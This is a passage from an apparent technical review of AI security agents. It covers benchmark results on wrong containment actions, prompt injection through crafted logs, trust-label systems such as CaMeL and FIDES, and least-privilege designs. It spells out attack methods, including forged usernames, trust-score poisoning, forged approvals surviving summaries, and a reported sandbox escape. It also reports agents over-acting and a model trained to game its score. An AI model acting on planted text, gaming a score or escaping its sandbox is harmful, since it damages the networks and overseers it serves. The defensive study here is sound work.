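GPT-5.2 took wrong actions in 33 of 40 episodes (interval 68% to 91%), and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 18 of 40 (31% to 60%). These intervals don't overlap, so the two models probably differ on scenarios like these. The intervals for Gemini (42% to 71%) and DeepSeek (50% to 78%) overlap with both, so the study can't reliably rank all four models.

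The true uncertainty may be larger. The paper describes 40 scenarios at the "standard" difficulty level but lists only 20 in its evaluation data. If Barnes ran each of the 20 twice, the second run adds less information than a new scenario would. At worst, it adds none, and the intervals widen to 61–93% and 26–66%, which overlap slightly.

The false positive rate also depends on both whether an agent acts at all and whether it chooses the right target. Sonnet 4.5 contained something in only 25 episodes, and it chose at least one wrong target in 18 of them (72%). The same calculation gives 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2, and differences this small could easily be chance. Sonnet's lower false positive rate therefore comes mostly from the 15 episodes in which it did nothing.

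All four models took between 0.42 and 0.44 wrong actions for each correct one, so about three in ten actions were wrong. GPT-5.2's rate of 82.5% therefore does not mean that most of its actions were wrong. Barnes's blog post *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) warns that an agent with that rate "creates more incidents than it resolves", but GPT-5.2 took more than twice as many correct actions as wrong ones. Three wrong actions in ten is still far too many for an agent that can isolate an identity server.

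### How much the planted text contributed

The next table gives the share of episodes in which each model acted on planted text, as Barnes measured it:

| Model | Crude override | Imitation of security material | Complex attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 25% | 7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The pattern matches the log studies, where crude orders mostly failed and plausible notes often worked. In the middle column, the models differ by at most four episodes.

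Barnes detected these violations by text matching, counting any tool call that contained something found only in the planted text, such as a domain name. This would count an agent that sensibly searches the logs for that domain to find out whether it is real. It would also miss cases where the planted text persuades an agent to isolate a machine named elsewhere in the evidence, or to stop looking. The planted text could therefore have influenced agents more or less than the table suggests.

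The larger problem is that OpenSec has no scenarios without planted text to compare with. GPT-5.2 had violations in at most 13 episodes and wrong containment in 33, so at least 20 episodes had wrong containment and no detected violation. The text matching may have missed violations in some of those, but GPT-5.2 also repeatedly isolated the machine that the attacker would move to next and blocked harmless billing and human-resources domains. Barnes thinks the model learned in training that such targets matter and acted before checking.

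Other experiments also suggest that models over-react even without an attacker. When the prompt allowed fixes, Llama 3.3 70B issued a dangerous command in 44% of Shah's trials with harmless logs, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the over-reaction in OpenSec therefore probably comes from the models themselves, though the planted text adds an unknown amount. Running the same scenarios without that text would show how much it adds.

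The prompt may have encouraged action too, because it lists every containment tool and gives examples of how to call each one. The answer key also counts isolating the machine the attacker will move to next as a mistake, though some human responders might defend that as a precaution.

### No penalty for letting the attack continue

OpenSec's score doesn't penalise missed containment. Barnes designed it this way to measure whether actions are correct before measuring whether they are complete. An agent that never contains anything would have a false positive rate of zero.

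According to the blog post, Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 episodes. In each, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then submitted a report, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage. A SOC might well prefer GPT-5.2's mistakes to that outcome.

The scoring also has a weakness in the other direction. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, lists a maximum penalty for wrong actions of 1 point per type. After two wrong isolations, a third lowers the score by only the 0.1 points for the extra step, so an agent can raise its score by isolating machines until it finds the right one. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the four but also the lowest average score, 2.37 points, against 3.07 for GPT-5.2 and 3.45 for DeepSeek.

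Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these scores. It contained something in 75% of episodes, but a correct target in only 47.5% and a wrong one in 70%. According to Barnes, training on the scores made the model act more often without checking first. A SOC that trains or selects an agent on a similar score risks the same result.

### Newer models in February 2026

Barnes had added four more models by 19 February 2026:

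| Model | Episodes with any containment | False positive rate | Evidence-gated action rate | Time to first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | step 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | step 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | step 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | step 10.6 |

Sonnet 4.6 took a wrong action in 37 of 40 episodes, about twice as many as Sonnet 4.5. Both newer Anthropic models were also more susceptible to planted text that imitates security material, with violations in 45% (Opus 4.6) and 42.5% (Sonnet 4.6) of episodes. Barnes had suggested that Anthropic's written principles for its models, which put safety first, might explain Sonnet 4.5's caution. That explanation is doubtful because the two newer models had the highest false positive rates of all eight.

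Sonnet 4.6 also had the best evidence-gated action rate, which measures whether an agent fetched trusted evidence about its target but not whether that evidence justified the action. An agent can look up a machine, find nothing wrong and isolate it anyway. Requiring a lookup before containment would therefore achieve little unless software also checked what the lookup found.

Waiting longer didn't noticeably improve the models' choices either. GPT-5.2 Codex first acted at about step 4 and chose wrongly in 62% of the episodes in which it acted, the lowest share of the eight models. Kimi K2.5 waited until about step 11 and was wrong in 86%. The agents seem not to have used what they found in the extra steps to rule targets out.

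The models may perform better in a product than they did under these test settings. Barnes capped each reply at 600 tokens and used default settings, so Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not reason before answering. Kimi reasoned by default and still made many wrong choices.

All of these models now have successors. *SecRespond* (2026), a July test of how agents respond after a break-in, includes the later Claude Opus 4.7. On one of its checks, blocking the attacker's address at the firewall, the average score for the response plan rose from 0 for Opus 4.5 to 1 for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Opus 4.7. These scores show progress in planning a correct block, but they give little indication of how often an agent would also block something innocent.

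### Actuator hijacking

OpenSec's containment actions change only a simulation. In 2026 Nguyen tested a deployed detection-and-response system in which a language model reads the logs and sends its decisions straight to a firewall. Nguyen calls the attack "actuator hijacking", where the actuator is the part of a system that carries out a decision.

The attacker in this threat model has no access to the SOC and can only cause logged activity on a monitored machine, which any intruder does anyway. Nguyen distinguishes five kinds of attack, including suppressing detection, turning enforcement against the defender's own network, and corrupting the account of an incident.

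The undefended system took a harmful action in three of eight test scenarios, and in one of those it blocked its own network gateway. It took no harmful actions in any of the eight when a defence limited it to choosing targets from log fields of trusted origin.

Eight scenarios are enough to prove that the attack is possible but not to estimate how often it works. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 14% to 69% without the defence (three successes in eight) and 0% to 32% with it (none in eight). If the defence had no effect and the three successes were spread at random over the 16 runs, all three would land in the undefended runs one time in ten. Nguyen also notes that the study covers only one model and one deployment.

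Nguyen describes it as the first end-to-end demonstration on a real system of this kind. The claim is narrow because Pasquini and colleagues had already used false log entries in 2025 to steer IT-operations agents into harmful repairs.

### Acting early or waiting for confirmation

*PocketAgents* (2026), a design for autonomous defence agents, starts from the problem that attackers can move faster than people can sort alerts. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security operations centre (SOC) agents, gives more weight to false alarms and argues that SOCs lose money through wasted attention rather than missed attacks. Whether speed or avoiding false alarms matters more depends on the machine.

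Let p be the probability that a machine is compromised, D the damage prevented by isolating it now instead of after a check, and W the cost of isolating it wrongly. Isolating it at once is worthwhile if

p × D > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W ÷ (W + D)

Suppose wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs €500 in lost work, and leaving a compromised one connected during a half-hour check costs €10,000. The agent should isolate the laptop once the probability of compromise exceeds about 5%, so most of its isolations could reasonably turn out to be wrong. If wrongly isolating dc-01 costs €1,000,000 and a half-hour delay during a real intrusion costs €500,000, the threshold rises to 67%. A single false positive rate for all machines, like OpenSec's, doesn't reflect this difference in thresholds.

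The speed of the check also matters. If software can query a second sensor in a minute and the delay costs only €20,000, the threshold for isolating dc-01 without the check rises to 98%. A fast, independent check on a few critical systems therefore avoids much of the conflict between speed and accuracy. Laptops don't need one, because wrongly isolating a laptop costs little.

Crafted evidence distorts this calculation by raising the agent's estimate of p without changing the true probability. In the web-04 example, the username that names dc-01 should barely change the estimate for dc-01, because anyone who can reach the login service could have typed it. *SENTINEL-RL* passes highly uncertain decisions to a person, which helps with ambiguous evidence. This may not help against a convincing forgery, because the agent would then be confident in its decision.

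An attacker can also gain from a wrong isolation after the SOC has reversed it. *SENTINEL-RL* lists abandoning the tool among the consequences of false positives. A SOC that switches off automatic containment after two or three outages goes back to responding at human speed, which may be what an attacker planning a real intrusion wanted.

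## Provenance: tracking where evidence came from

Provenance is a record of where a piece of evidence came from and the steps it passed through. If such a record showed that a stranger had chosen the username in the web-04 example, software could stop that text from affecting the agent's judgement of dc-01.

### A faithful record of a lie

Who recorded an item, who chose its content and whether it is true are separate questions. The answers can differ even within one log entry:

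| Field | Who recorded it | Who chose the content | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Login service | Login service | Yes, if its clock is right |
| Source: web-04 | Login service | Login service, from the connection | Yes |
| Result: failed | Login service | Login service | Yes |
| Username: a statement that dc-01 is the source of the intrusion | Login service | The intruder | No |

If the login service signs its entries, a valid signature shows that the service wrote this one and that nobody has changed it since. The username is then certainly exactly what the intruder typed, but it is not evidence about dc-01.

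A trust label shows how far the origin of a piece of data can be relied on. A single label for the whole entry would mark either the false statement as trusted or the sound fields as untrusted, so each field needs its own label. Labels also cover only the first two questions, because a field can be true even if it is untrusted, and a trusted sensor can be wrong.

### The lowest label wins

When an agent draws a conclusion from several items, the conclusion takes the lowest trust label among them:

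label(conclusion) = min(label(input 1), label(input 2), …)

A finding based on a firewall record and a stranger's username is therefore only as trustworthy as the username.

The rule goes back to the integrity model that Kenneth Biba developed at MITRE in the 1970s. Military computers already had rules to stop secrets from flowing down to people with lower clearance. Biba reversed them to stop unreliable data from flowing up into reliable data. In the strict version, a program may not read data below its integrity level or write to data above it. A looser version lets the program read anything, but its level then drops to that of the least reliable data it has read. An analysis agent has to read hostile text, so only the looser version suits it.

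*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more informative label, which lists everyone who could have written an item. A conclusion's label combines the lists from all its inputs. These lists show an analyst whom to suspect and help determine whether two sources are independent.

Untrusted text can also influence an action without supplying any part of it. Suppose a playbook isolates the identity server whenever an alert mentions one. The server's name comes from a trusted list, but the alert triggers the isolation. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, therefore also takes into account the labels of the conditions that led to an action. Similarly, if an agent searches the text of log entries, an attacker's wording can determine which entries it finds, so even a trusted field may be in the results because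 of the attacker.

### How CaMeL and FIDES enforce the rule

A language model that reads a label may ignore it, so ordinary code has to enforce the rule. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this by dividing the agent in two. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design, which works as follows for a request to isolate the machine behind the latest alert:

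1. A privileged model reads the analyst's request but not the evidence. It writes a plan as a short program that fetches the alert, extracts the name of the attacking machine and isolates that machine.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools. It records where every value came from and who may read it.
3. To extract the name, the interpreter gives the alert to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the requested kind of value.
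4. The interpreter gives the returned name the labels of the text it came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

The username can still make the quarantined model return "dc-01". But the privileged model never reads the username, so the intruder can't add steps to the plan. The returned name is labeled untrusted, so the policy can block isolation of the machine.

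CaMeL completes its plan before the agent reads any evidence, but an investigator usually decides what to check next after seeing the last result. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step in turn. When a tool returns a field less trusted than what the model has read so far, FIDES stores the field and shows the model only a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text. It can also read the text directly, but doing so lowers its own trust label, and the policy then blocks tools that require a trusted decision.

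FIDES policies can set a different requirement for each part of a tool call. A SOC could accept untrusted text in the description of an incident ticket but require a trusted value for the machine to isolate. A policy can also allow a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because a single bit can't contain a planted instruction.

### What enforcement costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. The planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies on. But when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 59% for email and calendar work, and from 98.8% to 52.5% for banking. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy correctly blocked.

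*Trident* (2026), a newer design published in November, comes with 45 tasks that nearly all depend on what the agent reads. One asks the agent to deal with whatever a caterer's email requests. The study used older models because the newest ones already resist most standard attacks:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack: GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack: Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded: GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded: Sonnet 4.5 |
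|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| FIDES with human approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

The last two rows assume that a person approves every request. If the person rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack would succeed against either design. Both designs required approval about once per task, which is too often for a SOC with thousands of alerts a day. With GPT-4.1, Trident also cost about 10 cents per task, versus about 1 cent for the undefended agent.

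CaMeL completed only 116 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 others, its policy refused an action that contained nothing from the attacker, because the action depended on untrusted data. Stronger models can write better plans and reduce other failures, but they can't remove a task's dependence on untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL cut task completion on another benchmark by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

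Trident permits some of this dependence and measures it. Its planning model never receives untrusted text, but it can send a quarantined model queries that have a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among three suppliers counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An attacker who controls answers totalling b bits can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different courses of action. The typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, which allows at least half a million courses. The measured protection came from the policies, human review and keeping untrusted text from the planning model, because the limits on bits were too high to stop anything.

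One bit would be enough for the attacker in the web-04 example. If the planning model's query is whether the evidence shows that dc-01 is the source of the intrusion, the attacker only has to make the quarantined model output "yes". Trident also protects payments by taking the account number from the company's supplier records instead of the email. A SOC could similarly take the target from a list of the company's machines, but this gives much less protection. The attacker wants the agent to isolate one of those machines, so the choice of machine has to come from a trusted source too.

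### Why the strict rule would stop a SOC from acting

Label creep is the spread of low labels as untrusted data contributes to more and more results. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in groups of agents that divide up a task, without using language models. Connecting the agents directly instead of through a coordinator reduced the spread, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. None of the arrangements prevented it, and the researchers conclude that such systems also need a controlled way to relax labels.

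*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. It removed more of the unnecessary labels than any of seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%. This helps when an agent has read irrelevant text, but in a SOC the untrusted text is often relevant evidence.

Attackers influence nearly everything a SOC investigates. Even a firewall's record of an attack exists only because somebody attacked. If any attacker influence made a record untrusted, the agent could never contain an intruder.

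A more useful test is whether the attacker could have produced the value without doing what it describes. Anyone can type "dc-01" into a username field. But to make the firewall record a completed connection from web-04, the attacker normally has to connect from web-04, so that record can count as trusted evidence about web-04. A record of a single packet is weaker evidence because, with some protocols, the sender can forge the packet's source address.

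### Raising a trust label

Some untrusted claims turn out to be true and important, so the SOC needs ways to raise their labels. It can use deterministic checks, human confirmation and independent sensors.

A deterministic check is ordinary code that gives the same answer however persuasive the text is. It should raise the label of only the claim it tested. Code can confirm that "dc-01" is the name of a real machine, but this doesn't make that machine the source of an attack. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a SOC agent. One forbids blocking an address that came from untrusted text, and another forbids isolating a machine before a confirmation step has run. Their software checks the whole plan before any tool runs, and it caught all seven plans they wrote to break the rules. But the second rule requires only that the confirmation step ran, whatever it found, and the OpenSec results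 showed that a lookup alone doesn't stop an agent from choosing the wrong target.

A person can confirm either an action or the data behind it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with ten things to do. If the user confirms the email once, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. The paper's agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and plans ahead to avoid breaking policies. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed human help about 19 times over a benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed almost as many tasks.

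Confirming a whole log entry would be dangerous in a SOC, because it would also mark a username supplied by the intruder as trusted. The analyst should confirm a single claim, such as "dc-01 opened these connections", and see which field of which record it came from. Software should record that origin instead of the agent, because an agent misled by the username may describe it as a finding.

### When two sources count as one

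Agreement between independent sensors can justify an action that neither would justify alone. Suppose the chance that dc-01 is compromised is 1% before any report, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that each of two sensors is 20 times as likely to report an attack from dc-01 if the machine really is compromised:

odds after both reports = 1/99 × 20 × 20 ≈ 4, or a probability of about 80%

In the earlier cost example, this passes the 67% threshold for isolating dc-01 at once. But if the second report repeats the first, it adds nothing, and the probability is about 17%. If the intruder could have written both, the reports are about equally likely whether or not dc-01 is compromised, and the probability stays near 1%.

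Labels that list the possible writers of each item help test whether two items are independent. They are not independent if an attacker could have falsified both through a single machine, account or data feed. The log and the EDR on web-04 are different products, but an intruder with full control of the machine may be able to falsify both. Two sensors that send their records through one collector both depend on that collector. Detection software doesn't remove this dependence. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on detecting intrusions on individual computers, reports that none of 14 papers on detection from a machine's behaviour states any assumption about whether its evidence is intact.

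A reputable tool can also repeat an attacker's claim. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a coding assistant that gave little weight to claims from the web. A false claim about the project's database failed when it came directly from the web but always succeeded when it came through a tool the assistant trusted. It failed again when the software kept the claim's original label. A threat-intelligence service that accepts public reports could pass on false claims about an address in the same way.

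Applied to web-04 and dc-01, the test gives:

| Evidence | Who could have falsified it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Username that names dc-01 | Anyone who can reach the login service | Nothing about dc-01 |
| SIEM alert that quotes the username | The same people | Nothing further |
| web-04's own report of attacks from dc-01 | The intruder on web-04 | Nothing about dc-01 by itself |
| Source field of the failed login | Someone who controls the login service | Unusual activity on web-04 |
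| Firewall record of web-04 contacting an unfamiliar address | Someone who controls the firewall | Unusual activity on web-04 |

Three items in the table implicate dc-01, but one intruder could have produced them all, so they don't justify isolating it. The two items that implicate web-04 come from separate systems that the intruder doesn't control. They may not prove that web-04 is compromised, but they justify a closer look at it.

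### A trust score that learns

Fixed labels can become outdated, for example when an attacker takes over a log collector that the SOC still trusts. Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (2026), proposes a score that changes with experience. It is part of Agent-Lock, software that checks a SOC agent's actions before they run. Each combination of source and field has a score τ between 0 and 1. After an action, the software updates the score of every item of evidence that the agent used:

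new τ = (1 − η) × old τ + η × outcome

The outcome is 1 if good and 0 if bad, depending on whether later evidence confirmed the threat and whether the action was safe. The rate η determines how fast the score changes. Disruptive actions on most machines require evidence with a score above a threshold. Addington gives no values for the rate or the threshold, so the following examples use 0.2 and 0.7, respectively.

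A sensor's score of 0.9 falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 after one bad outcome and to 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576 after a second. The sensor can then no longer justify a disruptive action.

An attacker can use this to discredit an honest sensor. The attacker relays an attack through an address that many customers share. The firewall records the address accurately, the agent blocks it, customers complain, and the SOC counts the outcome as bad. Two such outcomes take the firewall's score below the threshold, even though all its records were true. Two good outcomes would raise the score to 0.729, but Agent-Lock updates scores only after it carries out an action, so the firewall can't recover through actions that its low score prevents.

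An attacker can also raise the trust score of a field that anyone can write to. Suppose the user-agent field starts at 0.1. The attacker scans the company's website from five rented addresses, each time truthfully stating in the user agent that the scanning address is malicious. If the agent cites this text along with the firewall's records, each correct block raises the field's score, to 0.28, 0.424, 0.539, 0.631 and then 0.705. A sixth message can falsely report the address of the company's payment provider as malicious. The threshold might not prevent the first five steps, because Addington's sample blocking rule checks only the first item of evidence, while the update raises the score for every item.

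A lower rate slows both tricks, but it also makes the score slower to reflect a real takeover. At a rate of 0.02, the attacker would need 55 good outcomes instead of five to earn trust, but a sensor that an attacker had really taken over would lose it after 13 bad outcomes instead of two.

Addington proves that bad outcomes can only reduce the set of disruptive actions that pass the provenance check. The proof doesn't cover good outcomes, which can enlarge the set. A separate rule protects Tier-0 assets regardless of the scores. In a test with ten planted instructions, none succeeded with the provenance check on and eight succeeded with it off. This supports checking where evidence came from, but Addington does not test whether the scores are learned correctly.

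A SOC could make the score safer by giving each field a fixed ceiling based on who can write to it. The user agent would then stay below the threshold however often its values had been accurate. The SOC could also update a field's score according to whether its own claim was true, which would avoid penalizing the firewall in the first example. However, ceilings can also block true claims. The coding assistant in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* resisted false claims from the web, but it also rejected a correct one.

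### Labels lost in summaries and handovers

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term "laundering" for information losing its origin and then appearing more authoritative than it should. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this happens between agents that CaMeL protects individually. A coordinating agent fetched a list of job applicants from a database that contained a planted order to email the list to an outsider. It summarized what it fetched in its instruction to a second agent, whose job was to send messages. The second agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so it sent the email. Sentry's agent Seer laundered a false error report in a similar way.

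The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions and data in separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past CaMeL on individual agents used this kind of laundering.

Labels can also disappear without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested models that had to approve or refuse risky actions after reading a note that each action was authorised. DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved 6% of the actions when the note included the word "unverified" and 98.5% when it didn't. Ordinary software steps that shorten an agent's notes lost the meaning of that word in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the models were small, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial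 products. Instructions to distrust unverified claims helped some of the deciding models but made others refuse legitimate requests.

A long investigation can also fill the context window, and the harness then has a model summarise the conversation. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested this step in nine coding agents. Five first turn the conversation into plain text, with a tag before each message to show who wrote it. When a file contained a forged tag and a false approval, their summaries attributed the approval to the user in 87% to 100% of tests. The other four, including Codex and Gemini CLI, store each message's author separately from its text, and the attack never worked on them. In a SOC, a forged approval from a log entry could stay in the summary after the entry itself has left the context, and later authorise an isolation.

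Checking the summary afterwards only partly solves the problem. Dabirsiaghi's code compared the summary with the user's real messages and caught 77% of the forgeries, but it could do this only because the harness still had those messages. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that filtering stored summaries by origin failed when the summariser had already discarded the origin.

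The harness should therefore store labels as data outside the text and calculate a summary's label from its inputs. But if a summary takes the lowest label among its inputs, one hostile username would make a summary of fifty log entries untrusted. Passing on each claim separately, with a link to the field it came from, avoids this. If a triage agent then proposes isolating dc-01, the software can follow the link to the username field and refuse the proposal, while the claim about web-04 keeps the higher label of the source field.

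## Least privilege: limiting what a misled agent can do

Filters, training and provenance checks each let some crafted evidence through or block much of the agent's useful work. A SOC must therefore plan for an agent that accepts a false record and tries to act on it. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, limits the damage whatever the model concludes.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain endorsed this rule in May 2026. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), warns against ever giving agents broad access and advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that advice would rule out any agent that can isolate a server. A July statement by the Australian Signals Directorate alone (2026) is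 less strict, recommending that organisations start with lower-risk uses and extend an agent's powers as confidence grows, with human approval for high-impact actions.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

GitHub, which hosts software projects, separates reading from acting in the agents it offers for routine project work. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the design:

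1. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment in which it can read the project but not change it.
2. To post a comment or propose a code change, the agent writes a request to a buffer.
3. After the agent has exited, ordinary code checks the requests. It drops any kind of action that the project's owner hasn't allowed, enforces a maximum number (such as three proposed code changes per run), and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.
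4. A separate job with its own limited permissions, as GitHub explains in its current documentation, carries out the requests that remain.

In a SOC, the investigating agent would be able to search the SIEM but not use the EDR's isolation function. It would submit a proposal such as "isolate web-04", and a separate program would check it before carrying it out. Unlike CaMeL, which keeps hostile text away from the model that plans, this design lets the model read everything but gives it no direct way to act.

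The separation fails if the acting part simply accepts the reading part's conclusion, as Cursor did with Seer's. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) therefore puts ordinary code between them. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor runs it, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate applies fixed rules, so persuasive wording in the evidence can't produce an exception.

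Read access can also do harm when an agent can publish what it reads. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack on GitHub's agents that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. The researchers planted text in a public issue. The agent that read it could also read private projects and post public comments, so it could leak private data through an action its owner had allowed. A SOC agent that searches every log and replies to people who report phishing has the same combination of permissions.

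### Narrow credentials that expire

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a designer can limit access. The examples here apply them to a SOC:

| Level | What the designer limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | A phishing agent has no isolation tool |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No isolation during the first check of an alert |
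| Argument | What the tool may affect | Employee laptops, but not servers |
| Data | How much of a result reaches the model | Login records without session keys |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A log-searching sub-agent can't disable accounts |

Many products limit only which tools an agent can use, so an agent with permission to isolate machines can isolate all of them, even when its current task concerns only one.

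Keys that never change make this worse, because an intruder who steals one can use it for months. So do keys that several agents share, because nobody can tell from the log which agent acted. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision long after the reason for it no longer applies. A safer system checks each request. For instance, once the gate accepts the proposal to isolate web-04, it could issue a credential that works only for that action on that machine and expires after two minutes.

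A narrow credential gives little protection if the agent was misled into requesting it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a manipulated prompt can lead the agent to request more access than the task needs. If the gate issues whatever the agent requests, a misled agent that asks to isolate dc-01 will receive a credential narrowly scoped to that action.

### Analysing samples without networks or secrets

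Friendly Fire showed that an agent may run a program when the user only wanted a review. An agent that examines untrusted files should therefore work in a sandbox that contains no keys worth stealing and has no route to the company's network. The agent may still need to reach a language model over the internet, which normally requires a key. GitHub keeps that key in a separate proxy, which adds it to the agent's requests on the way out.

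Jing measured how much a sandbox contributes. The September 2026 test included 117 working attempts to get dangerous actions past the controls on a Windows computer:

| Controls | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All the checks except the sandbox | 30.8% |
| All the checks and the sandbox | 7.7% |

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Runs on the real sandbox gave a similar total, 5 of 66, but often differed on individual cases. In a direct comparison, switching the real sandbox off changed 45 of 88 attempts from refused to executed. Even with the sandbox on, one attempt silently deleted a file outside the area the agent was supposed to stay in. The deployed system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%.

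Researchers disagree about whether sandboxes make AI code review safe enough. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, the primary account of Friendly Fire, calls sandboxes "not sufficient" for agents that can run arbitrary commands, because an attacker who can run code inside a sandbox can look for a flaw that lets them escape. The institute's summary goes further and predicts that all commonly used mitigations "will fail to protect against this attack".

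Vaughan, in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, replies that Codex's default settings already block most of the attack. They disable network access, have the operating system prevent writes outside the project folder, and require the user to approve commands. Even if the attacker's program ran, it couldn't download more malware or send out stolen data. Vaughan accepts that a tired user might approve the script, and suggests adding a rule that blocks scripts from the project under review. Judging by Jing's 43.6%, a rule that only inspects the text of commands would help but miss a great deal.

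Neither side tested the step they disagree about. AI Now didn't try to escape from a sandbox, and Vaughan doesn't report running the attack against the default settings. The Australian Signals Directorate's July statement offers some support for AI Now. In a test of maximum hacking ability, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to escape their test environment, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident shows that a strong attacker can defeat a serious test environment, but OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, so it doesn't show how often malware would do the same.

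AI Now's broader prediction goes beyond its evidence. An attacker needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox, and gains little from taking over a temporary machine with no keys and no network. But a sandbox contains only the program, and the agent's report has to leave it. If the agent wrongly reports that the sample is harmless, the damage happens outside the sandbox.

### A fixed list of actions

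An agent that writes its own commands can do anything its account can. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, remove that freedom. (XDR, extended detection and response, combines EDR with records from other sources.) Their system works as follows:

1. The model reads an incident and picks an intent from a closed list: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a fixed template.
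2. It supplies the target, such as an address or a process number.
3. The central server checks that the intent is on the list and that the target has the right form.
4. The server inserts the target into a fixed command template for the machine's operating system.
5. Software checks the finished command for programs that aren't on an approved list and for special characters that could add a second command, and the machine then runs it.

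Planted text therefore can't insert the attacker's own command into the system the way it did in Agentjacking. It can only influence the choice of intent and target.

The researchers ran three simulated attacks against a live installation that used a small open model. From 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, each 19 to 58 seconds after the alert. In the password-guessing attack, all 36 proposals were to block the attacker's address, which was correct. In another attack, the model proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field, an error the form check would have rejected. In the attack with a stolen account, it proposed blocking the attacker's address four times and never proposed disabling the account. The paper counts this attack as contained because the action was on the list, but an intruder with a working password can log in again from another address. All 41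 actions needed manual approval and none ran, so the test covers the proposals but not their effects.

A second layer uses NeMo Guardrails, an open-source safety toolkit, to screen the model's inputs and outputs. It detected 94.5% of 200 hostile texts, compared with 25% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. Median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Most of the hostile texts were harmful requests taken from public test collections and formatted as logs, so the 94.5% is a poor guide to how well the layer detects false repair notes or claims of authority, which caused more trouble in the log studies.

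When the screen blocks an input, the main model never receives it, so the SOC has to count the entry as "not analysed". Otherwise an attacker could hide a real attack by adding an obvious injection to it.

### The harm that an allowed action can still do

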